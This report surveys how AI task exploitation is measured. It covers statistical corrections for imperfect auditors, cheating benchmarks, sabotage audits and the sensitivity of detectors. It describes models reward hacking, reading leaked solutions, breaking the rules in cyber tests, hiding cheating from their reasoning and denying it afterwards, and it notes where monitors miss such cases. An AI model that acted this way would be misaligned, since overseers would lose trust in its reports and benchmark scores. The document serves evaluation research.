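If people have to label runs anyway, they could count the exploits in a random sample and ignore the auditor. At low base rates this often works better than correcting the flags. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a smaller variance for the same number of labels, assuming the auditor can read an unlimited number of runs. For an auditor with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, it does so only when the base rate is between about 17% and 83%. With 99% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, the base rate has to be above about 1%. They also tested seven language models as judges of which chatbot answer people preferred, and none was accurate enough for the correction to give the smaller variance.

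There are also ways to combine the two. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the auditor's flag rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts the amount by which the auditor over-counted on the labelled ones. A refinement called PPI++ starts with the labels and uses the flags only for a small adjustment:

estimate = exploit rate in labelled runs + λ × (flag rate in unlabelled runs − flag rate in labelled runs)

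The weight λ is set to minimise the variance of the estimate, and is about 0.5 in the running example. Suppose people find exploits in 2.2% of the labelled runs, and the auditor flags 2.5% of the labelled runs but 2.1% of the rest. The labelled runs probably contain a slightly higher share of exploits than the rest, so the estimate falls to 2.2 + 0.5 × (2.1 − 2.5), or 2.0%. When the auditor is poor, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a number close to zero and becomes unstable.

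If people label 1,000 of the 10,000 runs, chosen at random, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Approximate 95% margin around 2% |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.4 points |
| Labels alone | ±0.9 points |
| PPI | ±0.9 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.7 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods in theory, in simulations and on real data. They proved that with large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge, and that PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible in this setting. The real data were people's votes between answers by Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They gave each method the human labels for a random 10% of the votes and an AI judge's verdicts for the rest. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27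 to 30 with PPI++.

The judges were weak, with s − f between 0.14 and 0.46, and there were only forty or fifty labels, so Rogan–Gladen would perform less poorly in an audit that could afford stronger judges and more labels. The simulations also don't go below a base rate of 10%. The proof covers lower rates, but only for samples large enough to contain a reasonable number of exploits.

When labels are scarce, another option is to restrict s and f to plausible ranges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) takes those ranges from the labelled sample, then finds the failure rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate that best fit all the data. This adds a little bias but reduces variance. Compared with similar methods, it lowered mean squared error by at most about 9%, or about 30% when the method also split the data by the judge's confidence.

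Rogan–Gladen has an important advantage over PPI and PPI++ in audits of rare exploits, because it doesn't need the labelled runs to be a representative sample of the runs under audit. At a base rate of 0.1%, a representative sample of 1,000 runs contains about one exploit. Researchers therefore plant exploits or label suspicious runs first, and half of the resulting sample may be exploits. Lee and colleagues showed that PPI becomes biased when the labelled sample has a different base rate, whereas Rogan–Gladen does not. Rogan–Gladen only needs s and f to be the same in the labelled sample and the audited runs, though a later section shows that sensitivity can change with the base rate. Auditors who over-sample suspicious runs can also reweight the labels to match the full population, if they know how likely each run was to be picked.

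### No false alarms, or no flags

If people check every flag and reject the wrong ones, f is close to zero and the formula reduces to p = r/s. The rate of confirmed flags, r, is then a lower bound on the base rate, p. In the running example, r is 1.2%, and the auditors need to know the sensitivity, s, to calculate that p is 2%.

Without such a check, the flag rate is a lower bound on the true rate only when misses outnumber false alarms, which happens when p is greater than f/(1 − s + f). For the auditor in the example, this threshold is 2.4%.

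Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, relied on a lower bound of this kind. They showed nine models politically sensitive images, or named the subjects in text, and used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge whether the responses advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. The judge flagged 10.9% of 21,708 responses. On 200 responses labelled by human experts, it caught 44% of the slanted ones and wrongly flagged only three others, so they interpreted the result as "at least 10.91%", which seems safe. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give a rate of about 21%, if the error rates from those 200 responses hold for the rest.

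The same reading is less reliable for small subgroups. The judge raised three false alarms among 159 clean responses, a false-positive rate of 1.9%, which puts the crossover at about 3%. It flagged 1.6% of non-Chinese models' responses to English prompts, which false alarms alone could explain.

When an auditor flags nothing, the formula can't recover the base rate. It gives zero if f is zero and a negative number otherwise. The upper limit of 3/(ns) from the previous section still applies, but the sensitivity s has to come from another source, because an auditor that never flags anything would have produced the same result. If nobody has measured s, there is no upper limit. An ordering agent described later has this problem, because its checking gate flagged nothing and nobody had measured the gate's sensitivity.

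The measured sensitivity is also uncertain. If the auditor caught 6 of 10 planted exploits, its true sensitivity could be as low as 30%, so a cautious upper limit on the exploit rate is twice what a sensitivity of 60% would give. Having no flags at all can also be a sign that something is wrong with the auditor. An auditor with a false-positive rate of 1% should raise about ten false alarms in 1,000 clean runs. If it raises none, it isn't behaving as it did when it was tested, and its measured sensitivity probably doesn't apply either.

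### Comparing two models

Often people only want to know which of two models exploits its tasks more. That can be easier to determine than either model's rate. If there are no false alarms and the auditor has the same sensitivity s to both models' exploits, true rates of p₁ and p₂ produce flag rates of p₁s and p₂s, and s cancels from their ratio. For example, at 60% sensitivity, models that exploit 4% and 2% of runs would have flag rates of 2.4% and 1.2%, which are both too low but still have a ratio of two.

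False alarms pull the ratio of flag rates towards one. In the running example, halving the base rate only cut the flag rate from 2.18% to 1.59%, so a model that exploits twice as often as another can seem to do so only 1.4 times as often. The difference between the flag rates is safer in this respect, because the standalone f term cancels. The difference is (p₁ − p₂)(s − f), which has the right sign as long as s is greater than f.

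Yang and colleagues defend their comparisons on the grounds that s cancels, but they report those comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an odds ratio is close to a ratio of rates only when the event is rare. The approximation is reasonable for much of their data. But when they named a subject in text instead of showing an image, the judge flagged 36.5% of responses, and at 44% sensitivity the true rate would be above 80%.

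Their results also suggest that the judges were not equally sensitive to every group of models. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged the Chinese models 3.24 times as often as the others, while GPT-5.5, judging the same responses, flagged them 1.61 times as often. The two judges had almost the same overall sensitivity, 44% and 46%. If each had been equally sensitive to both groups and false alarms had been negligible, both ratios would have been close to the true one, so at least one judge must break those assumptions. The human labels gave a ratio of 1.60, though from only 200 responses. The data support the paper's conclusion that the direction of the effect is robust and its size depends on the judge, but not much more.

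When one model's exploits are harder to detect than another's, comparing flag rates can rank the two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A exploits 2% of its runs and the auditor catches 60% of those exploits, while model B exploits 3% and the auditor catches 30%. Their flag rates are 1.2% and 0.9%, so model B looks better even though it exploits more often. *It's Just a Small Weapon* measured sensitivities of 86% and 61%, a large enough difference that one model would draw about 40% more correct flags than others that exploited their tasks equally often.

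Correcting both flag rates with the same s and f doesn't help. The corrected gap is (r₁ − r₂)/(s − f), which has the same sign as the raw gap but is larger. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example with AI judges that marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's s − f was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and dividing the raw gap by 0.38 gives about the corrected figure.

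Measuring s and f separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, with labels for each model, estimated a difference of about 15 points, which was in the right direction but the wrong size.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check gives a clear warning in biology but is less reliable for close comparisons. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their difference in s − f was within the margin of error for both judges. The shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind, by 9 points with one judge and 6 with the other.

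Even if nobody has measured the audit's sensitivity for each model, we can work out how much the sensitivities would have to differ to overturn the result. If there are no false alarms, a model with three times as many flags as another exploits its tasks more often, unless the auditor is at least three times as likely to catch its exploits. A gap that large is possible but would need some explanation, whereas a model with only 20% more flags could easily be the one that exploits its tasks less. GPT-5.6 Sol leads in METR's detected cheating rate, perhaps partly because its cheating is overt and so easier to catch.

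## Tests that count how often models exploit their tasks

Published rates of exploitation in tests range from 0% to 100%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had both rates on a single benchmark, in different categories. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from how much opportunity a test gives a model to cheat and what the researchers count as exploitation.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

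Tests often contain shortcuts by accident. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, discovered that agents working on a hacking challenge had found the solution in a configuration file, where someone had left it by mistake. Git histories, which record the versions of a software project, can also leak solutions.

In July 2026, AISI published a count of cheating in its own cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The rules limit what the model may attack, and AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did anything else the rules forbid, even if the attempt failed. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat, but they searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer.

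The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates from AISI's chart. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and its Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These percentages are all consistent with 475 runs per model.

AISI counted cases of cheating with a language model monitor, which read the reasoning and actions in each run and labelled both the run as a whole and the individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many cases it missed. Separately, staff read the transcripts behind AISI's published capability results to make sure that cheating had not inflated them, but this review doesn't correct the cheating rates.

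AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. Its post doesn't give the estimated miss rate, so outsiders can't correct for missed cases as described earlier. The estimate could also be too low, since the test used only cases that people had already spotted.

The highest and lowest rates differ by 6.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points if the runs were independent. Neighbouring models are too close to rank. For Mythos Preview to cheat more often than GPT-5.4, the monitor would have to be at least 1.8 times as likely to catch GPT-5.4's cheating as Mythos Preview's. That seems unlikely, because AISI didn't have full access to GPT-5.4's reasoning, which should, if anything, make its cheating harder to catch.

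Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined accidental shortcuts in five existing benchmark suites. They checked 3,810 passing runs to see whether each pass was earned. A program first searched each run for warning signs, such as commands that read the git history. One language model then judged the run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement. The judges called a pass a "violation" only if they had evidence that an illegitimate route existed, that the agent knowingly took it, and that it was connected to the grade. They called an unearned pass "neutral" if the evidence fell short of that.

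The table shows results for SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix bugs in real software, and Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks. The unit here is a passed task, which counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it was a violation.

| Benchmark and model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Neutral unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 0% |
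| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 28% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro: GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 4% |
| Agents' Last Exam: Claude Fable 5 | 21 | 10% | 38% |
| Agents' Last Exam: Claude Fable 5.1 | 21 | 10% | 10% |

No model's violation rate was above 13% outside SWE-Bench Pro. Fable 5 had violations in 73% of its SWE-Bench Pro passes and in none of its 295 passes on MCP Atlas, which tests the use of software tools. Most of the violations on SWE-Bench Pro involved reading the official fix in the git history.

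The low rates for the two newest models are harder to interpret because Luo and colleagues used existing runs, which differed in their access to git histories and the internet. GPT-6 Astra may have ignored solutions that GPT-5.6 Sol would have copied, or it may have been unable to reach them. Luo and colleagues sensibly don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

### Answers left within reach

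The highest rates come from tests in which researchers plant a shortcut. *CheatBench*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, gives an agent a difficult assignment and leaves a clue to the answer nearby. In one task, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent is cheating if it tries to read that file, but not if it only notices the clue. Depending on the task, either a language model judges the whole interaction or a classifier uses a log of events to detect cheating.

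Most of the prompts don't forbid the shortcut. They describe a situation, such as a job interview or a competition, in which a person would understand that the work should be their own. In one, a manager sets a protein design task to assess the agent's ability. After seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at it, and opened the file with its next command.

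These are some of the rates in the September 2026 paper, in per cent:

| Agent | Overall | Maths research | Images | Creative writing | Client work | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 62 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39 | 82 | 57 | 0 | 45 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 92 | 70 | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47 | 90 | 90 | 35 | 55 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
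| Grok 4.7 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 15 |

The overall score averages ten categories with equal weight. One of them, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its probability estimates towards the user's opinion, so it isn't a rate. More than half of Opus 5.5's score comes from maths, where it often opened an archive containing a claimed proof. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are one point apart overall, but in a drawing competition Fable cheated in 90% of episodes and Astra in none. A different choice of categories could easily reverse their order.

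IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reported the same overall scores as each model's "cheat probability" and called Opus 5.5 the most trustworthy. Nearly every task in the benchmark contained a shortcut planted to tempt the agent, so Grok's score of 78% doesn't show that it would cheat on 78% of a company's ordinary work.

A planted shortcut only matters if the agent finds it, so the rate in these tests is

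rate = chance of finding the shortcut × chance of using it once found

If a model finds 40% of the shortcuts and uses half of those, its rate is 20%. A second model that also uses half but finds 90% has a rate of 45%, and the whole difference comes from finding more shortcuts. *CheatBench* compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three newer ones on matched tasks and found that the older models came across fewer clues and were less likely to act on the ones they found. Part of the rise in cheating between generations therefore comes from agents searching their surroundings more thoroughly.

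### Changing the test without changing the model

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests how changes to the environment affect exploitation. The tasks involve several steps, such as searching a large log file or training a small model, and all of them can be solved honestly. The environments have weaknesses that are common in public benchmarks, such as grader files stored beside the task's inputs. Fixed rules flag events in each run's log, such as reading those files. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, while solving the task honestly takes about eight.

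Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero (95% interval 10.0% to 18.5%). DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had an exploit in 0.6% of runs (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats the link as an association.

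Some of the paper's smaller figures are inconsistent. The intervals imply about 275 observations per model, or roughly 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Two exploits could produce rates above zero in at most two task families, yet the paper reports such rates for V3 in all four. The overall gap between the models is large enough that this inconsistency doesn't undermine it, but the rates by family need some explanation.

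Thaman then hardened the environments by restricting access to files, protecting the grader and checking intermediate steps. The models' average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks they solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models were the same throughout, so someone who saw only the second rate could easily attribute it to the models' good behavior rather than to the hardened environments.

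Models exploit their tasks more often when honest work is harder. Thaman built versions of the tasks with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but the same shortcuts. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, which had never exploited the standard versions, exploited 1.8% and 1.2% of the harder ones. Those two increases are too small to be statistically significant by themselves, but the rate didn't fall for any of the 13 models.

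Whether a model can see how it is scored can matter even more. Luo and colleagues cite an earlier METR result in which o3 hacked 30.4% of its runs on one suite of tasks and 0.7% on another. METR suggested that this was partly because the model could see the scoring function in the first suite. Prompt wording also matters. Cheating fell sharply when *CheatBench* replaced a request to beat the best chess algorithms with one to show chess ability against other players. An agent could arguably have read the original wording as an invitation to use a chess engine.

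A low rate in a hardened environment may also mean only that the known routes are closed. Luo and colleagues checked one repair that blocked access to a solution through the git history. The repair appeared to work when they replayed the old exploit, but it had left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and an agent read that copy in one of seven new attempts. They had to remove the copy and run fresh attempts before they could call the task repaired.

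### What counts as a case

A base rate also depends on the counting rule. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and passes 500 of them, 30 by cheating. It also tries to cheat in 70 attempts that fail. One researcher could report that the model tried to cheat in 10% of attempts, another that it cheated successfully in 3%, and a third that 6% of its passes came from cheating.

Published studies of hacking challenges differ in what they count as cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an earlier audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which found 16 cheats among 464 successful runs on Cybench, or 3.4%. That audit counted runs in which an agent passed by looking up a published solution or overwriting tests. *Every Model Cheats* also counts failed attempts and probing of the infrastructure, and it flags any search whose query names the challenge. AISI's rates of 7.8% to 14.1% also include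 failed attempts, so we can learn little about which models cheat more by comparing those rates with the 3.4%.

The result can also depend on whether researchers require evidence of intent. On the same 21 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 had two violations each. With neutral passes included, 48% of Fable 5's passes were unearned, compared with 19% of Fable 5.1's. GPT-5.1 Codex had almost no violations on SWE-Bench Pro, but 30% of its passes were unearned.

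The count of violations is useful for judging whether a model cheats deliberately, but neutral passes matter just as much as violations for judging how far to trust a benchmark score. In one neutral pass, an agent put its tests in a new file when the task required an existing one, and the grader gave it full marks anyway. The pass was unearned because the grader was weak, but the agent hadn't obviously tried to exploit it.

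Luo and colleagues count only passed tasks. A model that stops exploiting a task often fails it, which removes the task from the calculation. Fable 5.1 passed 16 fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, but this explains only a small part of the fall in the violation rate from 73% to 11%, because Fable 5's rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. The rise from 24% for Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5 is, if anything, too small, because Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 had one, which gave Opus 4.7 more chances to record a violation.

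How cheating is scored can greatly change a measurement of a model's capability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the same behaviour gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting those runs as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures. Neither is obviously right, because a model that cheated might or might not have been able to solve the task honestly.

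### What the detectors may have missed

All of these rates were measured with detectors, and the checks on those detectors are fairly small. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs by hand. Three of the flags were wrong, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. The paper calls the first result a 6% false-positive rate, but 6% is the share of flags that were wrong, so the precision, as this report uses the term, is 94%.

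By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the second result, no exploits in 50 unflagged runs, is compatible with exploits in up to 5.8% of unflagged runs. Before hardening, the rules flagged 6.5% of runs on average. At that rate, correct flags make up 6.1% of all runs, and missed exploits could make up another 5.4%. The rules' sensitivity could therefore be as low as 53%, and the true exploit rate almost twice the published one. Nothing suggests that sensitivity is that low, but a review of 50 runs can't rule it out. Thaman calls the published rates lower bounds and warns that the rules may not recognise new kinds of exploit.

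Luo and colleagues had two team members label 39 runs independently. The two agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31, but those runs were probably easier to judge. The same person was stricter in all eight disagreements, so the definition of a violation is evidently open to interpretation. The automated judges also treated every pass as legitimate unless they found evidence against it, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

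Planting a shortcut makes detection easier because the researchers know which file to watch. That probably gives *CheatBench* high sensitivity to the cheating it was built to find. An agent that cheats in a way the criteria don't cover will still count as honest. According to the paper, a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the planted opportunities.

AISI found that models didn't consistently admit to cheating when asked, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their reasoning didn't always reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning at all in 87%.

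### From test rates to rates in use

Predicting how often a model will exploit its tasks in ordinary use requires knowing how often those tasks offer a shortcut. If a model takes half of the shortcuts in a test where every task has one, and only 1% of its real tasks have one, its base rate in use would be about 0.5%. The test can measure how often the model takes an available shortcut, but not how often real tasks offer one. The model may also take shortcuts at a different rate in real work, which can be harder than the test or give it access to different files.

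Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined this with Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays it out with the model under test. The invented code and instructions often reveal that the scenario is an evaluation, so the researchers gave the auditor real code, tools and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to use instead. Each scenario asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug and included a test that was impossible to pass, which the model was told not to edit.

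An AI judge measured realism by trying to pick out the audit from a pair of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real coding session. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The real materials raised the judge's error rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, but Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

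This is mildly reassuring about existing tests, but the experiment was small. With 50 audits per condition, it would usually miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The judge could still identify most of the audits, and Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which situation it is in. Sonnet 4.5 served as the auditor, the model under test and the judge of hacking, so any kind of hack it doesn't recognise would go uncounted in both conditions.

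In *CheatBench*, agents that voiced a suspicion that the test was about their honesty did not cheat less. Ghosh, by contrast, saw cheating drop by almost two thirds after telling the model about a reviewer. Both results can be right. An agent that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find the planted answer and to notice that something is odd, which could hide any restraining effect of suspicion. Ghosh's comparison avoids this problem because Ghosh deliberately changed the prompt and kept the tasks the same.

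Rankings of models, like the rates themselves, may not carry over from one setup to another. *CheatBench* ran six models twice, once on their developers' own agent software and once on a general-purpose alternative called Terminus-2. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest average cheating rate of the six on Meta's software, at 41.6%, and the highest on Terminus-2, at 96.6%. The other five models' averages changed by less than 12 percentage points. A company comparing models' cheating rates would therefore do better with rates measured on the software it plans to use.

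## Experiments that measure how often auditors catch exploitation

Most counts of exploitation come from detectors whose sensitivity nobody knows well. To measure sensitivity, researchers test auditors on transcripts that the researchers already know do or don't contain exploitation, then count how many cases the auditors catch and how many false alarms they raise.

The clean transcripts matter as much as the exploits, because an auditor who flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%, and only the false alarms on clean transcripts show that such an auditor is useless. The researchers also have to decide what counts as a catch. They can ask auditors only whether something is wrong, or also ask them to name the problem, which is much harder.

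### People auditing AI safety research

The most detailed recent test of human auditors was about sabotage, not reward hacking. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors would notice if an AI system doing safety research deliberately steered an experiment to a wrong conclusion. Current models can't do all of this research alone and don't appear to sabotage it unprompted, so a human researcher played the saboteur. The researcher ran ten new experiments honestly, then redid nine of them (three of them twice) with the aim of changing the main conclusion, for a total of 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones.

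Twenty-five auditors, with varying experience in machine learning and AI safety, carried out 104 audits, each of a single project. They had 90 minutes per audit, not counting time when experiments were running. They had more help than most people who review AI transcripts. They received the research question, the final report, the code and results, a log of file changes and terminal commands, and two audits of the project by Claude Opus 4.8. They could also consult any AI model released by 1 June 2026, rerun the code, and run new experiments with no limit on computing power. After each audit they learned the right answer, so they could improve with practice.

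The auditors knew that each project had a 50% chance of containing sabotage, and at the end they gave their own estimate of the probability. If an estimate above 50% counts as a flag, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments (a sensitivity of 55%) and 17 of 49 honest ones (a false-positive rate of 35%).

The auditors wouldn't have done well at a different threshold either. At 30%, they would have caught 82% of the sabotage but flagged 73% of the honest work. The AUROC, a common summary of performance across all thresholds, is the chance that a random piece of sabotage gets a higher suspicion score than a random piece of honest work. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect auditor gets 1. The auditors' AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77, so they may have done no better than chance.

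If 1% of projects contained sabotage and the error rates stayed the same, only 1.6% of flags would be right. Out of 1,000 projects, the auditors would flag about 349, including five or six of the ten sabotaged ones. A random selection of 349 projects would include three or four on average. Shenoy and colleagues offer the 1.6% as an illustration, not a forecast, since auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might behave differently.

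Auditors did even worse at identifying what was wrong. The 12 sabotaged projects contained 33 deliberate flaws, and auditors had five guesses per project. In 155 chances to identify a flaw, they fully identified it 27 times (17%), partly identified it 14 times, and missed it 114 times. Shenoy and colleagues pooled all the human audits, three to six per sabotaged project, and found 16 flaws that no auditor had identified even in part.

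Most of the auditors missed the same flaws, so an extra audit of the same kind added less than expected. The average audit scored 22%, with half credit for partial answers. Pooling the audits raised the score to 47%, but it would have reached about two thirds if every flaw had been equally easy to spot and the auditors' misses had been independent.

Shenoy and colleagues also gave the projects to nine AI models, which couldn't run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws and had an AUROC of 0.73, while GPT-6 Astra identified 26% and had an AUROC of 0.74. Both did better than the human auditors, although the 95% intervals for the differences include zero. The models found some flaws that every human had missed, and people fully identified one that no model found. The human and AI reports combined still failed to fully identify 13 of the 33 flaws.

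One researcher did all the sabotage, had unlimited time to think, and already had the honest results. A real saboteur might know less. The auditors got no bonus for catching sabotage, and people with more experience in safety research might do better.

On the other hand, this saboteur had to attack every project they were given, whereas a real one could choose. Of the attacks that the saboteur rated for difficulty, no person or model identified any flaw in the two they expected to be hardest to catch. (The auditors were no less suspicious of those projects. They just couldn't say why.)

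Honest research contains mistakes, dead ends and questionable choices, and an auditor who finds one can't easily tell whether it was deliberate, which helps explain the 35% false-positive rate. Many reward hacks are more distinctive, such as opening the answer file, so audits for them will hopefully be more accurate.

### Planted exploits and unprompted ones

Researchers can plant as many exploits as they need, but planted exploits may not resemble what models do by themselves. Unprompted exploits are realistic but rare, and researchers can only include the ones that somebody found.

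*EvilGenie* tested its detectors on unprompted hacks. Two coding agents, one running GPT-5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4, each attempted 154 hard programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. Several language models then judged the 308 submissions. According to the paper, 12 were hacks. As a judge, GPT-5 missed 2 of them and flagged 3 clean submissions, for a sensitivity of 83% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

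The count of 12 hacks appears to be one too high, since the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 11. Correcting it would change the sensitivity only slightly, to 82%. The small number of hacks matters more, because 10 catches out of 12 are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 52% to 98%.

The measured sensitivity may also be too high, because people reviewed only the submissions that at least one automated method had flagged, plus a few others, and assumed that the rest were clean. Any hack among the unreviewed submissions would count as a clean submission that the judge had rightly passed. If 1% of them contained a hack, the judge would have missed about three more, and its sensitivity would fall to 67%.

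*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) combines natural and synthetic hacks in HackBench, a benchmark of long runs by AI agents doing machine learning research. In early trials, the agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, and the hacks they did commit were of only a few types, so the benchmark supplements 41 runs containing natural hacks with 128 containing synthetic ones. To make each synthetic case, a language model inserted hacking commands into an honest run and edited the later outputs to match. Two other models checked the result, and people settled disagreements between them.

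To find natural hacks, GPT-5.6 Sol screened the runs for candidates, and people then audited what it found. The benchmark therefore omits any natural hack that GPT-5.6 Sol missed, which inflates the scores of monitors that tend to miss the same kinds of hacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is itself one of the monitors tested.

In HackBench, the monitor must name the exact commands that make up the hack. The median run has 264 commands, of which one is a hack. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 65%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a score of 65% on a run could mean that both are 65%, or that the monitor found every hacking command but only 48% of the commands it named were part of the hack.

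HackBench can't be used to estimate how many false alarms a monitor would raise in ordinary use, because all 169 of its runs contain a hack. A monitor could score well even if it would flag at least one command in every clean run. The benchmark is more relevant to a reviewer who already has a flagged run and wants to know which of its commands to read.

Li and colleagues' headline score averages natural and synthetic cases, so it doesn't show which are harder. Two other datasets allow a rough comparison. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them benign. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and the benign transcripts hard to recognise as benign. Three software engineers checked them and rejected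 about a fifth. MALT, METR's dataset of agent runs, contains real runs in which agents misbehaved, sometimes unprompted and sometimes at researchers' request.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) ran the same small detector, Qwen3.5-4B, on MALT and TRACE. The detector's AUROC was 0.88 on MALT's real exploits and 0.72 on TRACE's planted ones, so planted exploits aren't necessarily easier to catch. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and MALT contains only misbehaviour that its reviewers spotted.

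A compromise is to invite a model to exploit its task. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make its code pass the tests "by any means necessary". It took shortcuts in about 20% of the 40,552 runs in their test set. This method yields thousands of hacks that the model came up with itself, but a model that has permission to cheat has less reason to hide it.

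### What automated detectors catch

Quan and colleagues compared six inexpensive language models as detectors on 5,021 cases from six public datasets. The detectors had no special training and received only a transcript and a fixed prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean cases, and Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5%. If about half the cases are hacks, as the benchmark's construction suggests, their accuracy figures imply that both models caught around 90% of the hacks. GPT-5 Nano caught about 86% but wrongly flagged 35% of clean cases.

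The four strongest detectors were 25 to 28 percentage points less sensitive on MALT and TRACE, which contain long runs with many steps and tool calls, than on the other datasets. A detector that catches about 94% of hacks in the simpler cases would catch only about two thirds in the long ones. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in type of hack and method of labelling, so they can't say which difference is responsible. But audits of agents have to deal with long runs, so two thirds is a better guide to their sensitivity than 90%.

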